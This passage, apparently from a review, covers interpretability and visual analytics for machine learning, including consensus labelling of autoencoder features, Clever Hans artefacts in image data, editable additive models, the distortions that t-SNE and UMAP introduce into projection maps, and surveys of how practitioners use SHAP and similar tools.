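All three results suggest that most of the faults lie in the autoencoder, so rewriting the descriptions would not fix most of them. The smaller categories are much less certain. Expert 2's 1,187 cases of missed syntax came from six features labelled by hand, and Expert 1's 70 came from three.

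Kim and colleagues checked the labels on the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand. One of the researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features separately, and the researcher then settled the final answer after reading the model's reasons. The measure of quality was macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and averages the five results, with 1 as a perfect score:

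| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on the scores, no human judgement | 0.36 |
| One expert, by hand and by classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, by hand only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, by classifier only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined group's 0.62 reflects only human labels, because at least one expert had labelled each of the 233 features by hand. The other 16,151 features have only the classifier's labels. These may be better than 0.23 to 0.29, because the tool selected difficult cases for the experts, but nobody has measured this.

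The experts' clearest advantage over the fixed thresholds was in recognising noisy features. The experts identified 67 to 87 per cent of these features, while the thresholds flagged 10 per cent and classed 58 per cent as well explained. A stricter rule might have narrowed the gap, because the thresholds accepted a description with an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The experts made little use of the scores. Expert 1 disregarded them, Expert 3 said they had little influence, and Expert 2 consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. They found the chart of changing predictions more useful. Expert 1, who had done similar work in spreadsheets, said a tool like this "would have been much more convenient". All three found the last stage the hardest. Expert 3 wanted to type in text to test an idea about a feature, which Neuronpedia already allows.

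### Can agreement stand in for truth?

DECODE relies on agreement between language models because nobody knows the correct description of a learned feature. The idea comes from research in which several people classify the same interviews or documents, and their agreement suggests that the categories are clear. The usefulness of agreement between models depends on whether they make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three models describes a feature wrongly 20 per cent of the time. All three will be wrong about only 0.8 per cent of features if their errors are independent, but about 20 per cent if they always fail on the same features, in which case asking three is no better than asking one.

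The true figure for language models probably lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured it for DECODE. All three models read passages that activate the same feature, and their descriptions might all capture an obvious topic but miss a shared word ending. Kim and colleagues added the scores as a second check because agreement may reflect shared biases. But Llama, which writes one of the descriptions, also produces the fuzzing and detection scores for all three. Kim and colleagues argue that having Llama classify passages instead of rating descriptions reduces any bias towards its own description. This doesn't help if Llama links the passages to the same wrong idea when it writes and when it scores.

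A similar argument has arisen over attributions. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) cites work by Neely and colleagues, who question whether agreement with LIME or integrated gradients makes attention-based explanations valid.

Agreement can also influence people. Expert 2 read the groups of phrases before the passages. For one feature, the agreed phrase was "missing", and the expert marked the descriptions as inadequate after finding few matches in the passages. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features. The experts who read the passages first made no such reversals, so Kim and colleagues recommend that tools make users look at the evidence before the consensus. Three people are too few to show that reading order caused the difference, but the precaution takes little effort.

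Disagreement between descriptions is more useful than agreement for finding faults. If three descriptions of a feature conflict, either some of them are wrong or the feature has no simple description, and both are reasons to look closer. If they agree, the feature may still be faulty. In the "sta" and "state" pair, each feature had an accurate description, and the fault appeared only when an expert compared them. An engineer can reasonably use agreement to decide what to inspect first, but needs other evidence, such as new text or steering, before relying on a description.

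### From one discovery to a rate

One good case is enough to disprove a general claim. The "sta" pair shows that accurate descriptions do not guarantee a sound set of features, and the factory passage shows that a reasonable description can leave out part of what a feature does. Case studies also reveal how people work, including habits a designer would not have thought to measure, such as reading the consensus first.

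Case studies do not show how often a tool finds faults, because papers report successes but usually leave out fruitless searches. Users who look through thousands of features will also find some striking patterns by chance. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) includes a questionnaire for people who use machine learning, in which one respondent warned that steering a model's training through visualisations might lead users to "fish" for the results they want. Designers could reduce this problem by reporting how many items a user examined before finding the example in the paper, and by testing the pattern on data the user had not seen.

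Case studies also don't show whether a simpler tool would have been enough. A reader might have noticed the factory passage in a plain list of passages that activate the feature. Wexler and colleagues report that users of the What-If Tool discovered surprising facts about systems they had often already analysed with other tools. That is better evidence than findings from a first look at a new model, but the users might also have found something new by looking again with the old tools.

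A simpler method could compete with DECODE on its main result, the estimate that 43 to 46 per cent of features are noisy. That estimate depends heavily on the classifier, since the experts labelled only 18 to 24 per cent of features as noisy in their final classifications by hand. The features they classified were not a random sample, so neither range is dependable for the whole set. If an expert labelled 200 features chosen at random, the estimated share of noisy ones would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, apart from errors in the expert's judgement. This would take four to five hours at the three experts' pace and would need no classifier. It would not identify which of the other 16,184 features are noisy, which is what DECODE's classifier is for. Expert 1 similarly suggested that the tool display a random sample of the classifier's confident labels for checking, which would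 show how far to trust them.

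## Case studies: finding faults in data with explanations and maps

The students who explored a news classifier with SAEfarer could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. This matters because a new model trained on faulty data will probably inherit the fault. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reviews 143 papers on visual tools for machine learning and argues that developers can increasingly gain more by improving their data than their models.

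Data can have wrong labels, cues that give the answer away, too few records of some group, or traces of odd recording practices. An explanation can help reveal any of these faults, but only indirectly, because it describes what a model does with the data. Even if many photographs of horses in a dataset carry a source tag, it takes separate evidence to show that a particular classifier recognises horses by the tag.

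### A source tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. Their average precision on horses was nearly the same, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent, so no fault was visible in the test scores.

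Lapuschkin and colleagues found a fault in a set of horse photographs using heatmaps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that later did best on CLEVR-XAI. For some photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

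Because reading heatmaps one by one is slow, the researchers developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group produces an eigenvalue of zero, so three values near zero followed by a jump suggest three groups.
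5. Open the photographs in each group, with a projection map as an optional aid.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four groups of horse photographs. One contained horses with riders, and another hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two contained source tags, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The tags probably formed two groups because their position differed between the two formats. A cue that appears in a different place in every photograph might therefore form no group.

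The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again shows only that SpRAy can recover a known fault. Their result for aeroplanes is better evidence, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed that fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only through the grouping. The neural network needs square pictures, so the software had filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The fault came from preparing the data, so looking through the original photographs would not have revealed it.

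Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed both faults by changing the pictures. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the neural network's output for aeroplanes. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier recognised a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. They attribute the network's robustness to earlier training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. The two models had also trained on different editions of PASCAL VOC, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

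The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The labels in the data were correct in this case, but the collection probably had too few boats out of the water for the model to learn to recognise them there.

In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the horse analysis with ViRelAy, a tool that links a projection map of the heatmaps to the photographs. The map for birds was a single even cloud, while the map for horses had several small clusters at its edge. They opened one cluster and found a watermark in every photograph in it. They already knew about the fault, so this demonstrates the procedure but does not test it. The procedure also depends on the cue being uncommon. If every horse photograph had carried the watermark, the map for horses might also have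 been an even cloud.

The problem also affects models that learn without labels. In 2025, scientists at BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reported that several commonly used image models of this kind often produce representations that lead to correct predictions based on artefacts in the data. Common benchmarks do not detect this. Developers build other systems on such models, so one flawed representation can affect many of these systems.

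### Curves that doctors can edit

An additive model's curves are the model itself, so they show exactly which patterns it uses, but deciding whether a pattern should be there is harder. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets users select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it or make it rise steadily. Other panels show how the edit changes accuracy and which people it affects, and a history records each edit and the reason for it.

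The team included physicians, and one of them helped edit the pneumonia model that had given asthmatic patients a lower risk. The model's curve for age was also odd in two places. Predicted risk jumped between the ages of 86 and 87, and after 100 it fell to the level of someone 30 years younger. The drop may be due to chance, since the data include few people that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians feared that the model would deprive very old patients of care, so the team gave them the same risk as slightly younger people. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. The model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them, which lowered its accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the edit affected women disproportionately.

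For asthma, the team removed the effect altogether. No record needed correcting, because the pattern was true of the patients in the data.

A second model predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, using the records of 26,564 children. Its temperature axis ran from 10 to 120°F, which immediately revealed errors in the data. Predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F for no obvious medical reason. The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so any sepsis treatment came too late to be counted. The label depended on what doctors did within a certain period, so the model had learned their habits along with the signs of illness. The team flattened the dip.

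These edits depend on expert judgement, and the study does not test whether patients would do better with the edited models. Experts can also disagree about a curve. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model that predicted people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little more. Five thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought the model should not "punish people with no debt". Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. The disagreement is partly about what the bank should reward, so analysts cannot settle it from the data.

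Editing a curve also leaves the data unchanged, so the dip at 103°F will probably return if the hospital trains another model on the same records.

### Slices and groups of explanations

A curve for one feature can miss a problem that affects only people with a certain combination of features. *Slice discovery* searches for subsets in which a model makes unusually many errors. Suppose a loan model makes errors on 8 per cent of 10,000 applicants, but on 42 of the 120 who are self-employed and under 25. At the overall rate, that slice would have about 10 errors, so it has about 32 more than expected. Software can calculate this excess for every combination and list the largest first.

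The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty features with five values each give 4,750 slices defined by two features. Even if errors were unrelated to all of them, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would flag more than 200. An analyst should therefore check a suspicious slice on records that the search did not use.

Photographs and texts have no columns to combine, but software can group them by the model's internal activity and rank the groups by error rate. A person then has to work out what the members of a group have in common. For text, SAEfarer makes this easier by ranking learned features instead of groups.

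A slice may have a high error rate because it has too few training records, lacks some necessary information, or contains wrong labels, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell which. If a heatmap clearly marks a horse and the recorded label is "cow", the label is suspect. Having people relabel a sample without seeing the model's output can confirm whether the labels are wrong.

Slice discovery can also miss false cues. The Fisher vector classifier did well on horse photographs with source tags, so these would have looked like one of its best slices. To find such a fault, an analyst can group records by their explanations instead of their errors.

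*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) groups the records in a table by their attributions. It represents each record as a list of attributions and shortens the lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which they vary most. A clustering algorithm then divides the shortened lists into as many groups as the user requests. A projection map shows the groups next to bar charts of their average attributions. Users can make a new group by drawing a line around points on the map.

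Experts from a financial company used the tool on a neural network trained on 6,600 credit applicants. For some groups of applicants, the network relied on recent credit enquiries, and for others on the age of the accounts or on missed payments. One expert then replaced the most important features with random numbers and trained the network again. For about two thirds of the applicants, no feature now had a large attribution. For the rest, the network relied on a record without late payments.

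In a third case, the expert added columns of random numbers, which cannot help predict anything. These columns had small attributions in groups with clear reasons for their predictions, but relatively large ones in groups without clear reasons. The expert concluded that the network had been trained on too few applicants like those in the unclear groups, and considered generating similar records to train on. This is a plausible way to detect an under-represented group, but Chan and colleagues do not report whether extra records helped.

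Five other data scientists tried SUBPLEX, and most were sceptical of the map's layout, with good reason. To make the groups easier to see, the software shrinks distances within each group by 30 per cent for the points that anchor the map, and increases those points' pull on members of their own group by the same percentage. The clustering algorithm also returns the requested number of groups even if the data have none. A gap on the map is therefore weak evidence of a real division between applicants.

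### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

SUBPLEX strengthens clusters on purpose, but the two most popular methods for drawing projection maps can also do so unintentionally. t-SNE starts by turning the distances between records into probabilities. For record i, the probability assigned to record j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every other record k. The width σᵢ is small where records are crowded and large where they are sparse. A setting called perplexity controls it, and corresponds roughly to the number of neighbours that count. t-SNE combines the two directions into one value for each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of records.

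It then gives every record a position y on the map and calculates a similar value for each pair of positions:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

The algorithm moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which is zero only if the two sets of values match. The axes have no meaning, and the result can depend on where the points start.

UMAP links each record to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives each link the strength exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest one. The link to the nearest neighbour therefore always has a strength of 1, even if that neighbour is far away. UMAP then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

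Analysts also use these maps to look for groups of explanations. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes UMAP as a tool for this, but one that can produce false structures and too many clusters when mishandled.

### False neighbours and missing neighbours

Two common scores measure how well a map preserves neighbourhoods. *Trustworthiness* penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in the data:

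T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (r(i, j) − k).

The sum covers every case in which j is one of the k nearest points to i on the map but not in the data. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the nearest record to i in the data, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. *Continuity* penalises the opposite error, in which the map separates true neighbours:

C(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (s(i, j) − k).

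This sum covers every pair where j is one of the k nearest to i in the data but not on the map, and s(i, j) is j's rank on the map. Both scores are 1 for a map without such errors.

As an example, take four records with two numbers each, and a map that simply drops the second number:

| Record | Position in the data | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 |
| C | (7, 0) | 7 |
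| D | (1, 10) | 1 |

On the map, D is the nearest neighbour of both A and B. In the data, D is the furthest record from each of them, so it ranks third of three. With k = 1, each of these false neighbours adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the sum. The sum of 4 is multiplied by 2 / (4 × 1 × 4) = ⅛, so trustworthiness is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. In the data, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, but on the map each is only second nearest to the other. Each adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum for continuity, which is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

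*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) colours each point by its own precision and recall to show where the errors are, which an average over the whole map does not. A point's precision falls when it has false neighbours, and its recall falls when the map separates it from true ones. In one UMAP map, one class appeared to split another in two. The colours showed that the two halves belonged together, and another run with the same settings did not split them.

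### Clusters that the data lack

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that, under some standard assumptions about the data, t-SNE displays the clusters present in the data. An analyst looking at a map needs to know whether the clusters it shows are real. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show that t-SNE does not guarantee this.

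Their main proof adds the same constant c to every squared distance between two records. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²). The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the possible maps stay the same.

A t-SNE map can stay the same even when the clusters in the data almost disappear. Suppose records are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. The *silhouette score* measures this separation as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to a record's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Here it is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44 and the score falls to 0.04. t-SNE draws the same two clusters in both cases. Bergam and colleagues also made an impostor of a real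 dataset, with measurements of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its map was hard to tell from the original's.

Trustworthiness and continuity cannot detect the exaggeration. Adding a constant keeps the distances in the same order, and both scores use only the order, so the map gets identical scores for the real data and the impostor. The silhouette score of the original records does differ between the two.

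However, the groups may be real despite a low silhouette score. Random noise in many columns adds a similar amount to every squared distance, which can hide a real division. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE may be better able to filter out this noise because it ignores such a constant. The width of a gap on the map therefore does not indicate how far apart the groups are, even when they are real.

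Maps can also hide unusual records, which is a serious drawback when looking for faulty data. In t-SNE, the probabilities p(j|i) for each record i add up to 1 however isolated the record is, so the algorithm has to keep it fairly close to another record. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud. The fraudulent users were outliers in the data, but t-SNE mixed them in with the others, while a simple PCA plot kept most of them apart.

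A single added point can hide the clusters in a t-SNE map. The researchers drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. Adding 220 such points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the map's silhouette score for the articles' true topics. In early experiments, UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point but also drew nearly the same clusters for the impostor cells as for the real ones.

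### Checking a map

Rerunning the algorithm tests only whether its maps are consistent, not whether they are accurate. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, produced up to 1,000 UMAP maps of each of 31 datasets. For one dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed between runs. For points drawn from a plain bell-shaped cloud, the maps hardly changed, yet they showed dense and sparse areas that the cloud did not have. An analyst might wrongly conclude that these areas were real because they appeared in every run.

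For unstable maps, Nylund and colleagues align the runs and take the median position of each point. For maps that are stable but false, they change the data slightly before each run by adding noise or leaving out some records. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false structure with little effect on the usual quality scores. Larger changes generally made close neighbourhoods less accurate but improved several measures of overall structure. They also draw an ellipse around each point to show how far it moves between runs, but have not yet tested whether these pictures help people avoid mistakes.

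*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed small number of dimensions can keep all neighbours close and all other records apart, whatever settings are used. Analysts can still avoid some common misreadings. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), many articles confirm that distances between clusters on these maps do not represent distances in the data. The review also criticises selecting clusters with a plain rectangle or ellipse, because the selection may include false neighbours.

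*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises testing any insight from UMAP by experiment. To test a suspected false cue, an analyst can remove it from some records, add it to others and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. If a cluster seems to contain faulty records, it may be an artefact, so the analyst can open the original records and compare them with a random sample from elsewhere on the map.

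A fault that never appears as a cluster is worse, because nothing prompts the analyst to look for it. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives many examples of data with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show, even after attempts to tune it. The even cloud of bird photographs in ViRelAy is therefore weak evidence that the bird class contains no false cue.

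## Surveys, interviews and literature counts: how practitioners and researchers use these tools

In most of the case studies, people tried a tool that its designers had just built. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), studied two packages that were already public and widely used, SHAP and InterpretML. InterpretML fits an additive model and plots its curves. The researchers wanted to know whether data scientists could use the packages' visualisations to notice ordinary problems in their data and models.

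### Six planted problems

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built these problems into census data from 1994, which record whether each person earned more than $50,000, and into the questions they asked. Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model, six with InterpretML and five with SHAP:

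| What the researchers did | People who noticed the problem |
|---|---|
| Set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if filling in missing values | 4 of 11 |
| Divided federal employees among three names for the same category | 1 of 11 |
| Recorded education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Cut weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 of 11 |
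| Asked how to improve the model, given explanations for only 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

People did well on the last two questions, which they could largely answer from general knowledge of machine learning. They noticed the four faults in the data in only 11 of 44 cases. That count is generous, because the researchers included any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer, and each question pointed people to the affected column, a hint that an engineer working alone wouldn't get.

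Some participants noticed a fault in the visualisation but found reasons to accept it. The altered ages made the model's predictions spike at 38, and one InterpretML user wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, got the same result as SHAP and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same altered records, so it reproduced the error. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the visualisations at 5.6 out of 7.

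All eleven participants had one of the packages, so the study does not show whether they would have found more or fewer faults without it. Kaur and colleagues add that people might behave differently over a longer period.

### Few people could read the axis

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and packages. Participants could not explore the data themselves, but saw the output of commands that people in the first study had run. They described in their own words what the axes of each picture meant. One axis always shows a score for a feature's contribution, such as its SHAP value. The table gives the percentage of answers about this axis at each level:

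| Description of the score axis | Picture of one prediction | Picture of one feature | Picture of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Partly accurate | 16.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4 | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| No understanding | 54.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Many people thought the score was the model's prediction or the true label. Some only repeated the title, perhaps because they were in a hurry, but about half the answers showed no understanding. People still expected a lot from the packages, including automatic checks for social bias, which neither package could perform.

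Half of the participants saw pictures in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and their ratings of the model's readiness for use did not differ significantly from those of other participants. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above neutral. Participants with more machine learning experience read the pictures more accurately and gave lower ratings.

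InterpretML's users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP's users and found the work less demanding. This supports the case for readable models, but the two packages explained different models and drew different plots. Co-author Rich Caruana had also long worked on additive models, including the one for pneumonia.

### What practitioners report

More recent studies ask people about their own projects. *Position*, the 2026 paper on the field's foundations, includes a survey of 34 people who had used post hoc explanation methods. Of these, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry, so the results describe researchers better than they describe engineers.

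Eighteen respondents chose their method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and sixteen because it was popular. Only ten cited rigorous research. Several people in the 2020 study likewise trusted SHAP or InterpretML because it was public and popular. The twenty-four respondents who had used attributions named sixteen different techniques.

Checking the explanations was a common difficulty:

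| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Number of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 |
| Used a numerical metric | 12 |
| Ran a study with users | 4 |
| Did not check | 8 |

Respondents could choose more than one answer. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Five of the eight who did not check assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Some participants in the experiment by Krishna and colleagues had also relied on intuition. Automated scores seem more common for explanations written by language models, since the industry researchers Hossain and colleagues interviewed used them almost by default.

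Despite these problems, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. However, when Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked on explaining language models, most of them in industry, for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 11 said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible, because a method can help without being sufficient. The samples are also small and self-selected. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews, and *Position* warns that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer its survey.

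SHAP and LIME were the most common methods among the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed. Several had trouble comparing explanations from different methods, as Krishna and colleagues had found with data scientists. They also considered their usual methods impractical for large language models because of the computation required. The interviews ended in September 2024, so they provide little evidence of how engineers inspect today's much larger models.

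Practitioners increasingly adapt the output of SHAP and LIME to highlight the features that matter most to their audience, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review. In *Gamut* (2019), Hohman, Head and colleagues studied how data scientists used an interactive tool for additive models and found that they already tailored explanations this way. Tailoring makes charts easier to read, but it can hide faults. For example, if the engineers who explained the newsgroup classifier had shown only words about religion, nobody would have seen the long bar for "Posting".

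These studies do not measure whether the methods help. People who report that a method helped have usually not done the same work without it, and participants in the 2020 study were confident even though they missed most of the faults in the data. The studies also concentrate on explanation methods and do not count how often people use interactive visual tools. *Visual Analytics and Human Involvement in Machine Learning* (Eisler and Meyer, 2020) reviews the plots available for each step of the work, most of which are simple, such as line plots, scatter plots and heatmaps. The plots people use in practice may differ from those in the review.

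### Explanations of a model as evidence about the world

In the *Position* survey, 20 of the 34 respondents chose understanding patterns in data as a goal, making it one of the two most common. SHAP and LIME describe a model's predictions, so they do not directly show patterns in the data. If a loan model gives lower scores to people with small savings, SHAP can show how much savings contributed to each score. It cannot establish that people with small savings repay less often, let alone that saving more would help them repay.

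Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, counted how often business researchers make this leap. They collected 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, including 56 from leading journals. People and a language model classified each paper, and the researchers settled any disagreements between them. They looked for two kinds of claim:

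- *Direction*: whether a higher value of a feature goes with a higher or lower result. Three quarters of the papers made such claims.
- *Strength*: which features matter most. Almost all the papers made such claims.

Both kinds are legitimate if the result is the model's prediction. The researchers classified a paper as problematic if it treated the explanation as evidence about the real outcome. One paper, for example, took SHAP values to indicate which smartphone features customers prefer. The researchers found 42.5 per cent of the papers problematic. The rate was 16.1 per cent in the leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the other 125 papers. The classification depends on wording, so the researchers may have counted some papers as problematic because of a loosely written sentence that the papers' conclusions did not need.

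To test whether the leap is safe in practice, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets with known relationships, trained a model on each and compared its explanations with the truth. They measured strength by the rank correlation

1 − 6 Σ D² / [d(d² − 1)],

where d is the number of features and D is the difference between a feature's true rank and its rank in the explanation. If the true order of three features is income, debt, age and the explanation swaps the first two, the score is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. For direction, they changed one feature at a time and checked whether its attribution moved the same way as the true outcome.

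The explanations often looked right on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main data-related cause. Equally accurate models could also give different explanations, as Caraker and colleagues found when they retrained models on the same data. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations of several accurate models, since strong agreement was a good sign that the ranking of features was correct.

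That check would not detect errors in the records themselves. Any accurate model trained on the altered census data would probably associate age 38 with high income, so the models would agree because they had all learned the same error. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can use explanations to propose hypotheses about data but should test those hypotheses in other ways.

### How many papers include a study with people

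Researchers who develop explanation methods could test them on people to see whether they are misread. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many do. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also contained a term suggesting that people had evaluated something. They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic and found a study with people in 128, which is 54 per cent of the relevant papers they read and 0.7 per cent of all 18,254.

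The 0.7 per cent is better read as a minimum than an estimate, because the researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. It would miss a paper that used only the common phrase "user study", or words such as "participants" or "questionnaire", and any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. It would also have missed the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which involved more than 200 people, because the abstract refers to a "contextual inquiry" and a "survey of data scientists".

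Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found three times as much by counting differently. They searched titles from twelve leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2020, and read the main text of each relevant paper. *Position* gives a third figure, from a language model that answered questions about recent conference papers:

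| Study | Papers counted | How it identified studies with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | Terms in title or abstract, then reading | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce an explanation method | Reading the main text | 22% |
| *Position* | 617 papers from three machine learning conferences | A language model's answers | 11% |

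The figures come from different conferences and follow different counting rules, so they do not show that testing on people has halved since 2020. The language model's figure is also uncertain, because the researchers disagreed with 12 per cent of the 25 answers they checked, which were spread over 20 questions. That error rate is about as large as the share of papers the model found. It is reasonable to conclude that most papers in the field include no study with people, but that far more than 0.7 per cent of those introducing a method at a leading conference do.

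Counting studies with people does not measure their quality or what they found. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some asked little more than whether the explanation was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse one. In Nauta and colleagues' sample, experts in the subject took part in only 23 per cent of the studies with people, or about 5 per cent of all the papers. A paper is counted even if its explanations turned out to be useless, and one without such a study may still introduce a method that later helps people.

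### Which properties researchers score

Papers evaluate explanations with computed scores more often than with studies of people. Nauta and colleagues found some quantitative evaluation in 58 per cent of the papers they reviewed, while 33 per cent offered only selected examples. They list twelve properties of explanations, including correctness, compactness and how much control the user has. Most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of the twelve.

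Papers that scored only one property often scored *coherence*, which is how well an explanation fits what people already believe. Scoring coherence can favour the wrong explanation. For example, the heatmaps that showed a classifier relying on a source tag in the horse photographs studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues would have scored badly.

The choice of property also depends on the kind of explanation. *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, a survey from 2021, sorted the metrics of the time into three groups:

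| Kind of explanation | Examples of metrics | Property mainly scored |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model, such as a decision tree | Size of the model, strength of interactions | Simplicity |
| Attributions | Remove and retrain, sensitivity-N | Soundness, a part of faithfulness |
| Selected or constructed examples | Diversity of the examples | Simplicity |

The survey found that researchers running experiments with people had concentrated on subjective measures such as trust and confidence. This makes it hard to compare different kinds of explanation. A small decision tree that imitates a neural network can score well on simplicity and still describe the network wrongly. Attributions can be presented in a chart that hardly anyone can read and still score well on soundness. Neither a soundness score nor a confidence rating would have shown how few people in the 2020 survey understood the axis.
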